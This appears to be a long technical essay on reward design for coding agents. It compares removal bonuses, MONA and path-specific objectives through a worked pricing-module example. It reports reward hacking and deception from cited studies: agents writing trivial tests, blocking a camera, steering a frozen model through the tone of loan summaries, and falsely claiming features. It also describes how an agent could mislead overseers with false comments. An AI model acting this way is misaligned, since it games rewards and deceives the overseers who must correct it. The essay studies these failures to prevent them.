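| Removal cost | 12 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Three months of value | 30 | 27 | 21 | 0 |
| Reward if w = 0.5 | 54 | 27 | 50 | 30 |
| Reward if w = 1 | 78 | 27 | 79 | 60 |
| Project's value for the year | 132 | 108 | 124 | 84 |

The bonus works as the designer wanted on the tangled module, which scores lower than the clean one at any positive w. But the thin duplicate scores higher than the clean module when 21 + 58w is greater than 30 + 48w, or when w exceeds 0.9. The project would then get 124 points for the year instead of 132. If w exceeded 10.5, the agent would score highest by delivering nothing.

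In this example, w = 0.5 is the right setting for modules that the project replaces at month 7. Such a module gives the project 6y + 84 − r points for the year. The agent's reward is 3y + 30 − r/2, which is half the project's value minus 12, so the reward ranks these modules correctly.

That value of w is right only because the replacement comes after six months. If it came after T months, w should be 3/T. With a replacement after three months, w should be 1, and the thin duplicate would be the better choice, by 145 points to 144. With no replacement, w should be zero, and the thin duplicate would leave the project 36 points worse off than the clean module. The designer has to set w before anyone knows whether or when the code will be replaced.

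Even a removal penalty that is right for a typical module is too harsh on an unusually good one. Suppose a module yields 13 points a month and would take 60 points of work to remove, because most of the shop has good reason to use it. The project would keep it all year and gain 156 points. With w = 0.5, its author earns 39, far less than the 54 for the clean module. The bonus penalizes the author for a removal that the project would have no reason to carry out that year. This is fair only to the extent that somebody will eventually have to remove the module, or that its author could have served the same callers with less tangled code.

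### What the bonus pays for instead

Of the rewards considered so far, a bonus for modular and easily removed code opposes entrenchment most directly. Removal cost still affects the reward, but the agent now has an incentive to lower that cost. The problem shifts to other kinds of bad design, which appear when the agent lowers removal cost further than is useful.

Duplication is the clearest case. The thin duplicate's 124 points leave out the work of keeping the same discount rule in two places. The removal test misses this work because the duplicate is easy to delete however many copies exist elsewhere. Agents may not need much encouragement to duplicate code. Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear in which the share of copied and pasted code rose over time while the share of code that programmers moved and reorganized fell, but warns that this is weaker evidence than a controlled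 study. A designer could add a follow-on task that requires changing the rule everywhere, so that an author who had copied it would lose points.

The bonus also discourages agents from contributing to shared code. Suppose the agent notices that three parts of the shop round prices in slightly different ways. Writing one rounding function for all of them would help the project, but it would give the agent's module three outside callers that the remover would have to deal with. A private rounding function would not lower the bonus. O'Reilly's *Architectural Coupling* describes the aim as "appropriate coupling", meaning the connections that bring the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. A penalty per caller counts every connection against the agent, even one that benefits the project.

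Agents may also add needless layers. If the remover's work depends on how many places call the module directly, the author can lower that number by putting a wrapper around the module, then an adapter around the wrapper, each with its own settings. Putting every new feature behind a feature flag would make the features easy to switch off, but DoorDash has 1,659 obsolete flags, and its engineers estimate that removing one by hand takes an hour or two. Old flags can also be dangerous. Chandratre and Datar describe a trading firm that reused one during an update and set off $460 million of unintended trades within 45 minutes.

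Dividing a system into too many modules can make it harder to improve, even if each module is easy to replace. In a simulation described in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, too little modularity slowed improvement and could lock a system into an inferior design, while too much could stop improvement altogether and leave the system going round in cycles. Parnas noticed that a program can also run much more slowly if its modules constantly call one another's functions.

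Code can be hard to replace partly because of things outside the codebase, such as stored data. A real shop with two years of customers' orders in the old module's private format would need a converter to replace that module. The remover works on a copy of the repository, which probably doesn't contain those orders, so the author isn't penalized for the converter unless the designer adds realistic stored data.

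People's habits are harder to include. The shop's staff may have learned which discounts the old module applies first, and its customers' accountants may have built spreadsheets around the columns in its monthly report. No file in the repository records these habits, so no remover has to deal with them. The bonus gives the agent no reason to create such habits, since the agent's reward doesn't count value after three months. But if the company also rewarded the agent when its code survived, the agent could earn the full bonus for code that anyone can delete in a minute but that stays in use because hundreds of customers rely on its report format.

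## MONA: a short credit window with an overseer's forecast

The credit window is the period after an action whose outcomes count towards that action's reward. A short window, like Cursor's hour of feedback, takes away the reward for making code hard to remove but gives the agent no reason to make it easy to remove. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, keeps the window short and adds to the reward an overseer's forecast of how useful the work will be.

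### A three-month window

Suppose the reward for the online shop's pricing module is the value it delivers in its first three months. The clean module earns 30 points and the tangled one 27, which is the right order. A third module is good but tangled. It yields 10 points a month, like the clean one, but removing it takes 60 points. Switching to the better module at month 7 would gain only 24 points, so the project keeps the old one and ends the year with 120 points, compared with 132 for the clean module. But over the first three months, the third module earns 30 points, the same as the clean one. If a training group contained only these two, both would have an advantage of zero, and the agent would learn nothing about removal.

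Which of the two the agent writes then depends on its habits, unless the tangled one brings a small early benefit. In a three-month window, a module with a removal cost of 60 earns more than the clean one if it yields more than 10 points a month, but it is better for the project only above 11. When the agent collected its module's value for as long as the module stayed in use, the reward favoured the worse module at monthly yields between 5 and 11. The short window narrows that range to between 10 and 11.

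The window has to close before month 7. The project replaces the clean module after six months, so with a nine-month window it would earn 60, while the good but tangled one would earn 90. Giving later months gradually less weight doesn't solve this. If each month counted 20% less than the one before, the clean module would earn about 37 over the year and the good but tangled one about 47.

Some researchers train coding models one step at a time simply because it is easier. In the tasks in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), a model submits a complete program, sees the test results and tries again. *COBALT* (2026) treats such tasks as "one-step recoverable", which means that

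−1 ≤ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ≤ 0

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the model can expect from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect after taking action a there. A bad attempt does limited harm because the next one can replace the whole program. This is no longer true in a shared codebase once other code depends on a module. In the twelve-month example, the project loses 24 points if the model writes the tangled module instead of the clean one, which is more than the best module yields in a month.

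Giving each step its own reward doesn't necessarily shorten the credit window. *AttnSR* (2026) divides reward among the steps of a long task, but the final result determines whether those steps gain or lose reward. So a step whose benefit appears only at the end can still be rewarded.

### Adding an overseer's forecast

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that brings the most reward over the rest of the task:

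r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with two terms:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. The second, rᴬ, is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule, and can take as long as it needs. But the approval must not depend on what the action led to.

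By the paper's Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive on the situation sᵢ and the two rewards for that step, but not on any later situation or reward. An agent under ordinary training also has a control incentive on the later situations and rewards, up to the end of the task.

The proof applies Everitt and colleagues' path criterion. Under ordinary training, every later situation is on a path from the action to a reward:

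aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Under MONA, rⱼ no longer counts towards the reward for aᵢ, and no arrow runs from later situations to the two terms that do count.

Code that is hard to remove can stay in place for months, but under MONA that doesn't increase the reward of the coding agent that wrote it. MONA also helps when an agent keeps working on the same codebase. If only the agent understands the pricing module, it may do unusually well when it later adds the loyalty discount, but MONA doesn't credit that later reward to the agent's choices in writing the module.

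One path through removal cost remains:

- code written → removal cost → overseer's forecast → reward

Whether the agent gains by raising or lowering the removal cost depends on what the overseer forecasts. The table treats the first three months as one step and adds three possible forecasts for months 4 to 12.

| | Clean | Tangled | Good but tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in months 1 to 3 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
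| Forecast of the project's value | 102 | 81 | 90 |
| **Reward** | **132** | **108** | **120** |
| Same forecast, if the overseer misses the tangle | 102 | 99 | 102 |
| **Reward** | **132** | **126** | **132** |
| Forecast of the module's own value while in use | 30 | 81 | 90 |
| **Reward** | **60** | **108** | **120** |

An accurate forecast of the project's value separates the clean module from the good but tangled one, which the short window alone can't do. If the overseer assumes that every module takes 12 points to remove, the two stay tied and the forecast makes no difference. But if the overseer forecasts how much the module itself will deliver, the incentive to make code hard to remove returns, even though no one waits to see how long the code lasts.

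### Learning to write easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a task in which the agent writes ten tests for each Python problem and then writes code to pass them. A language model rates the tests for correctness but is not instructed to check that they cover the problem. The reward for the code is the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that the researchers told to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence which tests the agent learned to write.

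After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the training reward but lower on good tests that the agent never saw.

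An easy test, like a tangled module, brings no benefit when the agent writes it but makes a later reward easier to get. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, asked why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests, since they can be correct. Lindner answered that nothing in the reward would push the agent towards them, and that the rater probably favoured thorough tests a little despite its instructions. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

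So MONA removed the pressure to write easy tests, but the rater's preference may also have helped keep the tests good. Avoiding the good but tangled module would require a similar preference for the clean one. If the overseer scores the two the same, the outcome depends on how the model writes code by default, and Xiaomi's audits suggest that models trained on test results drift towards code that is harder to remove.

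The experiment is also far from real software work. Lindner said nobody would build a coding agent this way. He said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but couldn't get that kind of training to work when the project began. In a second language-model task, about loan applications, the agent learned to hide information in one step for use in the next under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

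### How far ahead the agent can look

Farquhar and colleagues varied the length of the credit window in a small simulated world. On a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns a point for each box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can score with both boxes by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view.

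The researchers based the forecast on an agent that did the task as intended. The approval for each move was the reward this agent could expect to collect afterwards. The researchers then varied the number of steps over which the learner maximized reward, from 1 to the full 50. With an accurate forecast, the one-step learner pushed in a single box, as intended, but learners that maximized reward over enough steps blocked the camera.

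Adding random noise to the forecast made the most short-sighted learners fail at the task, but looking further ahead compensated for the noise. Lindner recalled that with a noisy forecast, learners that looked roughly 5 to 15 steps ahead still behaved as intended. When blocking the camera took more boxes, learners could safely look even further ahead. A designer can't normally know how many steps a hack would need, so the paper recommends a cautious estimate.

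In another test, the agent blocked the camera every time at the start of training. Training with MONA stopped this, so the method can work even when the agent has already discovered the hack.

Random noise in an overseer's ratings is relatively harmless, as Lindner acknowledged. If the overseer sometimes rates a tangled module too high and sometimes too low, the errors will average out over many attempts. But an overseer who never notices undocumented behaviour, such as the pricing module's alphabetical product list, will make the same mistake every time, and more training will only reinforce it.

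A shorter window isn't always safer either. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one path brings rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another brings −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, picks the second and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step looks good by itself, and then exploit it. For these reasons, the paper doesn't guarantee that MONA prevents such hacks.

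*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the accurate forecast with one that a program learned from examples. In the original results, which Heath checked using the released data, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0% under MONA. With the best learned forecast, the agent also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with the accurate forecast.

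This result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. Heath also mostly ran each version once, and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Still, the result suggests that getting a usable forecast is the hard part.

### When a frozen model supplies the forecast

A designer could avoid relying on anyone's judgement by running a simulation, in which another model continues from the agent's work and the result becomes the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, where the agent summarizes an application and a later step decides on the loan from the summary alone. They had a frozen model, one that training doesn't change, make the decision from each summary, and used the score of that decision as the approval.

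The hack came back even though the agent was still optimizing a single step. The agent wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the correct answer in the made-up data. It learned to write more positive or doubtful summaries depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

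Nobody had trained the frozen model to read a hidden signal. It reacted to a gloomy summary much as a human reader might, and the agent found that reaction by trial and error. Freezing the model prevents the agent from coordinating with its own later self, but the frozen model's decision still depends on what the agent wrote. The path is

- summary → frozen model's decision → approval → reward

Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that no later step feeds into the approval. This kind of exploit may even be the easier one to learn. When Farquhar and colleagues looked at ordinary training on the same task, the agent first found a hack that also worked on a frozen decision-maker, and only later found a better one that relied on its own trained decisions.

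A reward for the success of a follow-on task, like the one proposed alongside CodeThread, has the same structure if a frozen agent does that task. The author can therefore earn reward by steering the frozen agent as well as by writing good code. For example, a comment might tell later programmers to add discounts by setting the shared discount variable. The frozen agent does so and passes its tests quickly, but one more part of the shop now depends on that variable.

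Steering would do more harm if the frozen agent decided whether to keep or replace the module. A comment such as "billing depends on this, do not remove" might be enough to make the agent keep the module, even if the comment were false. The training program could delete comments before the frozen agent starts, but names and file layout can steer an agent too.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with code. The frozen model in the loan task only had to say yes or no, whereas a follow-on agent has to produce something that passes hidden tests, so an author can't earn the reward just by making the task sound easy. The author could still make the follow-on task easier in ways that harm the project but don't show up in the tests.

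### Where the forecast comes from

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The first two depend only on an overseer's predictions, and the last is in effect ordinary training. The table applies all six to the pricing module, and its right-hand column follows from incentive analysis.

| Source of the approval | For the pricing module | How the author could exploit it |
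|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A maintainer judges whether they could build the rest of the shop on it | By making the module look simpler than it is |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to whoever continues | A maintainer estimates what the module will be worth to the project | The same |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders bet on how the project will do | By creating problems that traders see but the market's question leaves out |
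| A simulation in which the overseer continues | A frozen agent adds the loyalty discount | By steering the frozen agent |
| A simulation in which the agent continues | The agent in training adds it | By writing code that only it works with easily |
| The real outcome | The company waits a year | By any route that raises the outcome it measures |

According to the paper, the second option is likely to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. That option makes approval a kind of review, so the overseer needs the same independence as a maintainer giving a verdict.

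A better forecaster can make the problem worse. Suppose a company runs a prediction market on whether the pricing module will still be in use in a year. Good traders will notice the module's sixty callers, conclude that nobody will want to remove it, and bet on its survival. The company will then see a high price and reward the author for code that is hard to remove. The more accurate the traders are, the closer this reward is to an ordinary survival reward.

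### Forecasts against simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *RLHS*, because an AI system can influence an evaluator's forecast. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. When evaluators rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

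Liang and colleagues then had a model simulate what would happen after the purchase and showed evaluators the simulated outcome before they gave a rating. With this change, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. Language models played most of the shoppers and evaluators, but a study with human participants also favoured the new method.

Similarly, an author could describe the pricing module as self-contained and easy to replace, and a busy overseer might believe it. Simulating the module's removal would reveal the sixty callers that depend on it.

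Farquhar and colleagues reply that simulated outcomes allow multi-step hacks, as the frozen model did, and that other methods should handle single-step attempts to mislead an overseer. Each side has an experiment that shows the other's weakness. But RLHS has an advantage with shoppers that it would lose with code. The simulator can look up the television's real features without reading the conversation, so it can be independent of what the chatbot said. A simulated maintainer has to read the author's code, which the author could use to steer the maintainer.

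A project could combine MONA with simulated removal by giving the overseer the simulation's result as evidence instead of using it as the score. The overseer would see that the remover had edited sixty files and decide whether the shop needed that many links. The author would gain less from a misled remover, but could still gain something because the overseer may trust the simulation too much.

### An overseer who sees half the problem

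Filan put to Lindner a related objection to short-sighted training, which Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2020. If overseers judge an action by imagining its consequences, an agent can earn approval for a plan that will turn out worse than they imagine. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the opening of a book, and the reader approves because the book seems likely to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda.

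Lindner agreed that such behaviour could earn the highest reward under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Filan suggested that the danger lies with overseers who foresee the good-looking outcome but don't understand how the plan produces it. An overseer who can't foresee the outcome won't reward the plan, and one who understands how the plan works will reject it. Lindner thought that foresight without understanding would be rare.

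This might be common with entrenched code. An experienced maintainer could correctly predict that a pricing module will still be running in three years and take this as a sign of good work, without asking whether it will last because it is useful or because nobody can remove it. The designer can reduce the risk by having the overseer forecast the project's value and separately estimate how hard the code would be to remove.

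### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents still often hard-code answers to tests.

Dividing credit more finely doesn't necessarily help with such hacks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple simulated worlds and found that finer credit assignment and larger models both left the hacking intact.

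If a step is a pull request, a coding agent can also write a whole tangled module in one step. The result then depends on whether the overseer notices the tangle, as it does with a maintainer's verdict at merge time.

MONA also lowers performance, because the agent won't learn useful strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before they saw its brilliance. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that the experts took the move seriously once they saw it, so good evaluators might have given it a reasonable score. A maintainer might also come to accept an unusual way of storing prices after some thought. But a design whose advantages appear only after several further changes would be harder to recognize.

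In principle, the overseer doesn't have to be as good as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after it, a perfectly optimized MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval instead equals the reward expected from the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best strategy. Both results concern the reward as written, so an expert who earns reward by writing tangled code would be a poor baseline.

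In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe MONA as a way to remove the incentive for hacks that an overseer can't detect. But they say most of their team's work on overseeing stronger systems is on having AI systems debate each other, and they report no new MONA results.

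### Counting steps instead of months

A window that is short in time can still contain many of the agent's steps. Farquhar and colleagues count a new step whenever the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to, so each file it opens and each test it runs can be a step. One model in RepoClean took nearly 300 steps per task, so even a one-hour feedback window could cover a long sequence of choices.

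Suppose several agents rebuild the online shop together in an afternoon. One writes the pricing module in the first ten minutes, and within half an hour the others have added sixty callers. An hour later, another agent finds a better pricing library and has to decide whether to switch. In the twelve-month example, this decision came at month 7. If the first agent's reward includes how much of its code remains that evening, tangled code can earn more, although no human maintainer has seen it.

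The end of the window should therefore depend on events. For the pricing module, it could close when the agent delivers the code, before anyone else builds on it. Training must also not credit that delivery with later rewards. Even a fixed limit of several steps can let later rewards influence the agent a little, because its later choices inside the window are trained on rewards that arrive after the window closes.

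Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately. A single edited file is too small a step, because the overseer can't tell from it how the module will connect to the rest of the shop. If the step is the finished module in a 3,000-line pull request, the overseer may overlook the shared variable. The agent could instead submit the module's entry point and data format as a separate step. A maintainer can judge in a few minutes whether another module could take over those connections, and they are still easy to change because no other code depends on them yet.

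## Path-specific objectives: holding survival fixed when quality is scored

MONA removes every outcome after the current step from the agent's reward. A path-specific objective keeps later outcomes in the reward and removes only the agent's influence on one chosen variable. For the online shop, that variable could be the month in which the project replaces the pricing module. The company would score every module as if the project had replaced it on the same date, so an author couldn't gain by making a module harder to replace. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives in 2022, three years before MONA. They don't discuss code, so the pricing module example relies on incentive analysis.

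### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The company behind a recommender can't write down which beliefs its users ought to hold, but a recommender rewarded for clicks may still learn to change those beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no incentive to control beliefs than an incentive to encourage the "right" ones.

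A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. Designers may have no defensible way to rank the outcomes, or may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward. The reward may be illegal, as rewarding an agent for moving a market price might be. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the politics.

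The replacement date fits this description fairly well. No single date is best for every module. The project should replace the clean module at month 7, but it should keep a module all year if that module yields 13 points a month. An agent can also deliberately postpone the date by adding callers or a private data format.

The method also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do it much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when somebody presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, making users type "Delete my_repo" before they delete a repository prevents accidents but not sabotage. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason for sabotage and relies on the system to withstand accidents.

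### Scoring an action with one variable held fixed

In simplified notation, the score for an action a is

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

Here U is the total reward, Z is the delicate variable and ā is a default action. Z(ā) is the value Z would have had if the agent had taken ā. The designer also has to assume how the agent will act at later steps. The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so only the first term affects how actions rank.

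This resembles a difference reward, except that its first term combines the agent's action with a value of Z from a different history. In a difference reward, that term uses the value Z actually takes after the action. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains such combinations with the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects test results directly and through attendance. If attendance were the delicate variable, the score would use the test results students would get with the lecture online but with attendance as it would be if the lecture were not online.

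Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. Under the ordinary reward, the best strategy is to push. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, a coding agent scored like this could still take advantage of tangled code that somebody else wrote.

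Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent has no control incentive on the delicate variable, Z. Their proof removes every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from anything those actions affect. No path then runs from an action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, which Farquhar and colleagues later used for MONA too. The proof requires that the default value of Z doesn't depend, even indirectly, on what the agent does.

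### A recommender that stops profiting from changed tastes

The main experiment uses a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a small neural network picks article types for a sample of users and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they turn up more often. All users become more interested in whatever they have just seen. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

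Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, calculating it with default tastes instead of users' current ones. They tried three defaults: users' original tastes, the tastes users would have after random recommendations, and tastes that shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step.

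Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training. The default based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy fell only a little, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Removing the reward for changing users' tastes did not stop those tastes from drifting, however. Even random recommendations shifted them, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. Accurate networks caused faster drift because they showed users the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to new groups of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the networks more accurate.

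### One replacement date for every module

Suppose the default for the pricing module is to deliver the reference module from the discussion of difference rewards, which yields 8 points a month. The project would replace that module after month 6, so the company scores every module as if the project had replaced it then. The company can count either only the value the agent's module delivers in those six months or the project's value for the whole year, including the removal cost and the successor's 14 points a month.

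| | Clean | Tangled | Good but tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per month | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Removal cost | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Months the project really keeps it | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Project's real value for the year | 132 | 108 | 120 |
| **Score: module's value in six months** | **60** | **54** | **60** |
| **Score: project's value, replaced after month 6** | **132** | **78** | **84** |

Scoring by six-month value no longer rewards entrenchment. The good but tangled module actually stays for twelve months and delivers 120 points, but its author gets credit for only 60, the same as the clean module's author. The score doesn't penalize entrenchment either, so the agent has no reason to prefer the clean module.

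A three-month credit window produced the same tie, but holding the date fixed lets the company count more months. An ordinary window has to close before month 7, or the good but tangled module scores higher. If the reference module would have lasted nine months, both modules would get a path-specific score of 90, though the company would have to estimate what the clean module would have delivered in the last three months.

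Scoring the project's value breaks the tie. It deducts the removal cost from every author's score, even if the project would really have kept the module. A module that yields y points a month and has removal cost r scores 6y + 84 − r, so this score ranks modules exactly as the removal bonus did with w = 0.5. The agent has no control incentive on the replacement date, but it does have one on removal cost, which it gains by lowering.

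Like the removal bonus, this score can be too harsh on tangled code. With a removal cost of 60, a tangled module has to yield more than 18 points a month to outscore the clean one, although the project would be better off with the tangled module if it yielded more than 11. Six-month value is too lenient, but only when the tangled module yields between 10 and 11 points a month.

The company can't repair a pure survival reward by holding survival fixed. If the reward is the number of months a module stays in place and the company sets that number to 6 for every module, all attempts get the same reward and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, had this problem in one of two simple games. A player who knows a hidden number sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player earns points only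 through that bet. When the researchers cut the path from the signal to the bet, nothing the first player did affected its score, so it learned nothing.

The method worked in their other game. A defender, who is strong 90% of the time, either stands firm or retreats. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength. It averages 2.9 points if it always stands firm, which deceives the attacker when the defender is weak, and 2.8 if it plays honestly. Once the researchers cut the path through the attacker's decision, the defender learned to play honestly, because it could still earn the point for the action that suited its strength.

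Sahbane and colleagues also tried "shielding", in which a checker rejects deceptive strategies during training but otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. This produced the best honest strategy in both games. A similar checker for code would reject entrenched modules and let the agent earn reward for all others, including those that last because they are good. But the researchers' checker tested every possible situation in a tiny game, and a company would first need a reliable way to recognise entrenchment.

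### Setting the default date

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate what a trusted policy would have done. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or leave the variable at its starting value. The table applies all three to the pricing module, assuming that modules like it usually last eight months at this company. Each score is the project's value for the year.

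| Source of the default | Assumed replacement | Clean | Tangled | Good but tangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the reference module | After month 6 | 132 | 78 | 84 |
| The company's usual figure | After month 8 | 124 | 68 | 76 |
| Starting value (module in place) | Never | 120 | 108 | 120 |

In the recommender experiment, the starting value worked nearly as well as the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the starting value when the variable changes relatively little. But replacing a module is a large change. If we assume it never happens, the score leaves out the work of removing the module, so the clean module and the good but tangled one get the same score again.

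A default learned from past data can restore the incentive to write code that is hard to remove. Suppose the company trains a model to predict replacement dates, with the new module's number of callers as an input. The model learns that modules with sixty callers last all year, so it predicts twelve months for the tangled module. That module's credited value then rises from 54 points to 108, as under the original reward.

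Hiding the new module from the prediction model solves that problem but may leave a subtler one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which is rewarded for predicted clicks. If the prediction model learned from past users' clicks, a change in how users react to posts would change the predictions and therefore what the recommender learns to show. The recommender would be adapting to how posts influence users, although the causal diagram has no path from that influence to the reward.

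Kenton and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on analyses based on such diagrams, including the one behind path-specific objectives. They would trust the analysis only if the rule that produces each variable except the agent's decision is independent of the rules that produce the others. They also acknowledge that Farquhar and colleagues describe a way to calculate predicted clicks without learning them from past data.

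For code, the company's usual figure of eight months might come from projects where earlier versions of the agent had written tangled modules. If those modules raised the figure to twelve months, the score would no longer deduct anything for removal. An agent trained on each task separately couldn't plan this, but the figure would still get worse with each generation of the agent. Using projects from before the company had coding agents would avoid the problem, as long as they still resembled current projects.

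### Why experiments aren't enough

To score the tangled module, the company needs to know what that module delivers and when the project would have replaced a different module. It could run two similar projects, one with each module. Such experiments can be enough to measure effects within a single step, but they generally aren't enough for effects over several steps, however many projects the company runs.

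Farquhar and colleagues base this on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Experiments can't determine the effect if the agent's action changes a variable that then influences the reward through both a path the designer keeps and a path the designer cuts. The number of callers after the first month is such a variable. More callers may mean that the module is doing more useful work, and the score should count that but exclude the delay they cause in replacing the module. Computing this score would require a project with the agent's sixty callers when measuring useful work and the reference module's four when determining how long the module survives, and no real project can have both.

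A simulator can calculate this combination by running both histories with the same random events, as the wildfire benchmark does. But the simulation also needs a causal model of the project, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables.

The twelve-month example needs less simulation than most. Every module actually stays for at least six months, so the company can add up the value each one delivers in that time and only has to simulate the date. Scoring the project's value is harder because the project never removes the tangled module, so nobody observes the 60 points of removal work. Another agent would have to attempt the removal on a copy.

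An inaccurate default date still removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate variable, as long as the date doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the company assumes month 8 when the right answer is month 6, it gives monthly value too much weight relative to removal cost, but the agent still can't gain by postponing replacement.

### Harm the agent has no reason to cause

The proof shows that the agent has no reason to entrench code, but the agent may entrench it anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have started the fire even if the car hadn't been there, so destroying it wasn't part of his reason. Similarly, an agent may write tangled code only because it is quicker, and that code will still be hard to remove.

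Replacement dates don't look very stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Xiaomi's audits suggest that code can become harder to remove even when nobody rewards the agent for making it last. A useful module can also become harder to replace because it attracts callers, much as an accurate recommender shifts users' tastes faster. Six-month value relies entirely on such side effects being harmless. Scoring the project's value relies on this much less, because it penalizes code that is hard to remove whether or not the agent had a reason to make it so.

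In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that stability is a safe assumption, and cite the drift in the recommender experiment as evidence. They use a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes side effects of whatever the reward encourages. They also compare eight objectives for AI systems that can change what people want. One, which they describe as similar to path-specific objectives, scores each action by the preferences people would have had without the system.

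Carroll and colleagues judged the best strategy under this objective to be clearly undesirable in two of their five toy examples. In one, clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned, and they then respond less to what they see. A recommender that maximizes ordinary reward over a long enough period therefore mostly avoids clickbait. A recommender that maximizes the objective with unaffected preferences always shows it, because its reward is calculated as if users never became disillusioned.

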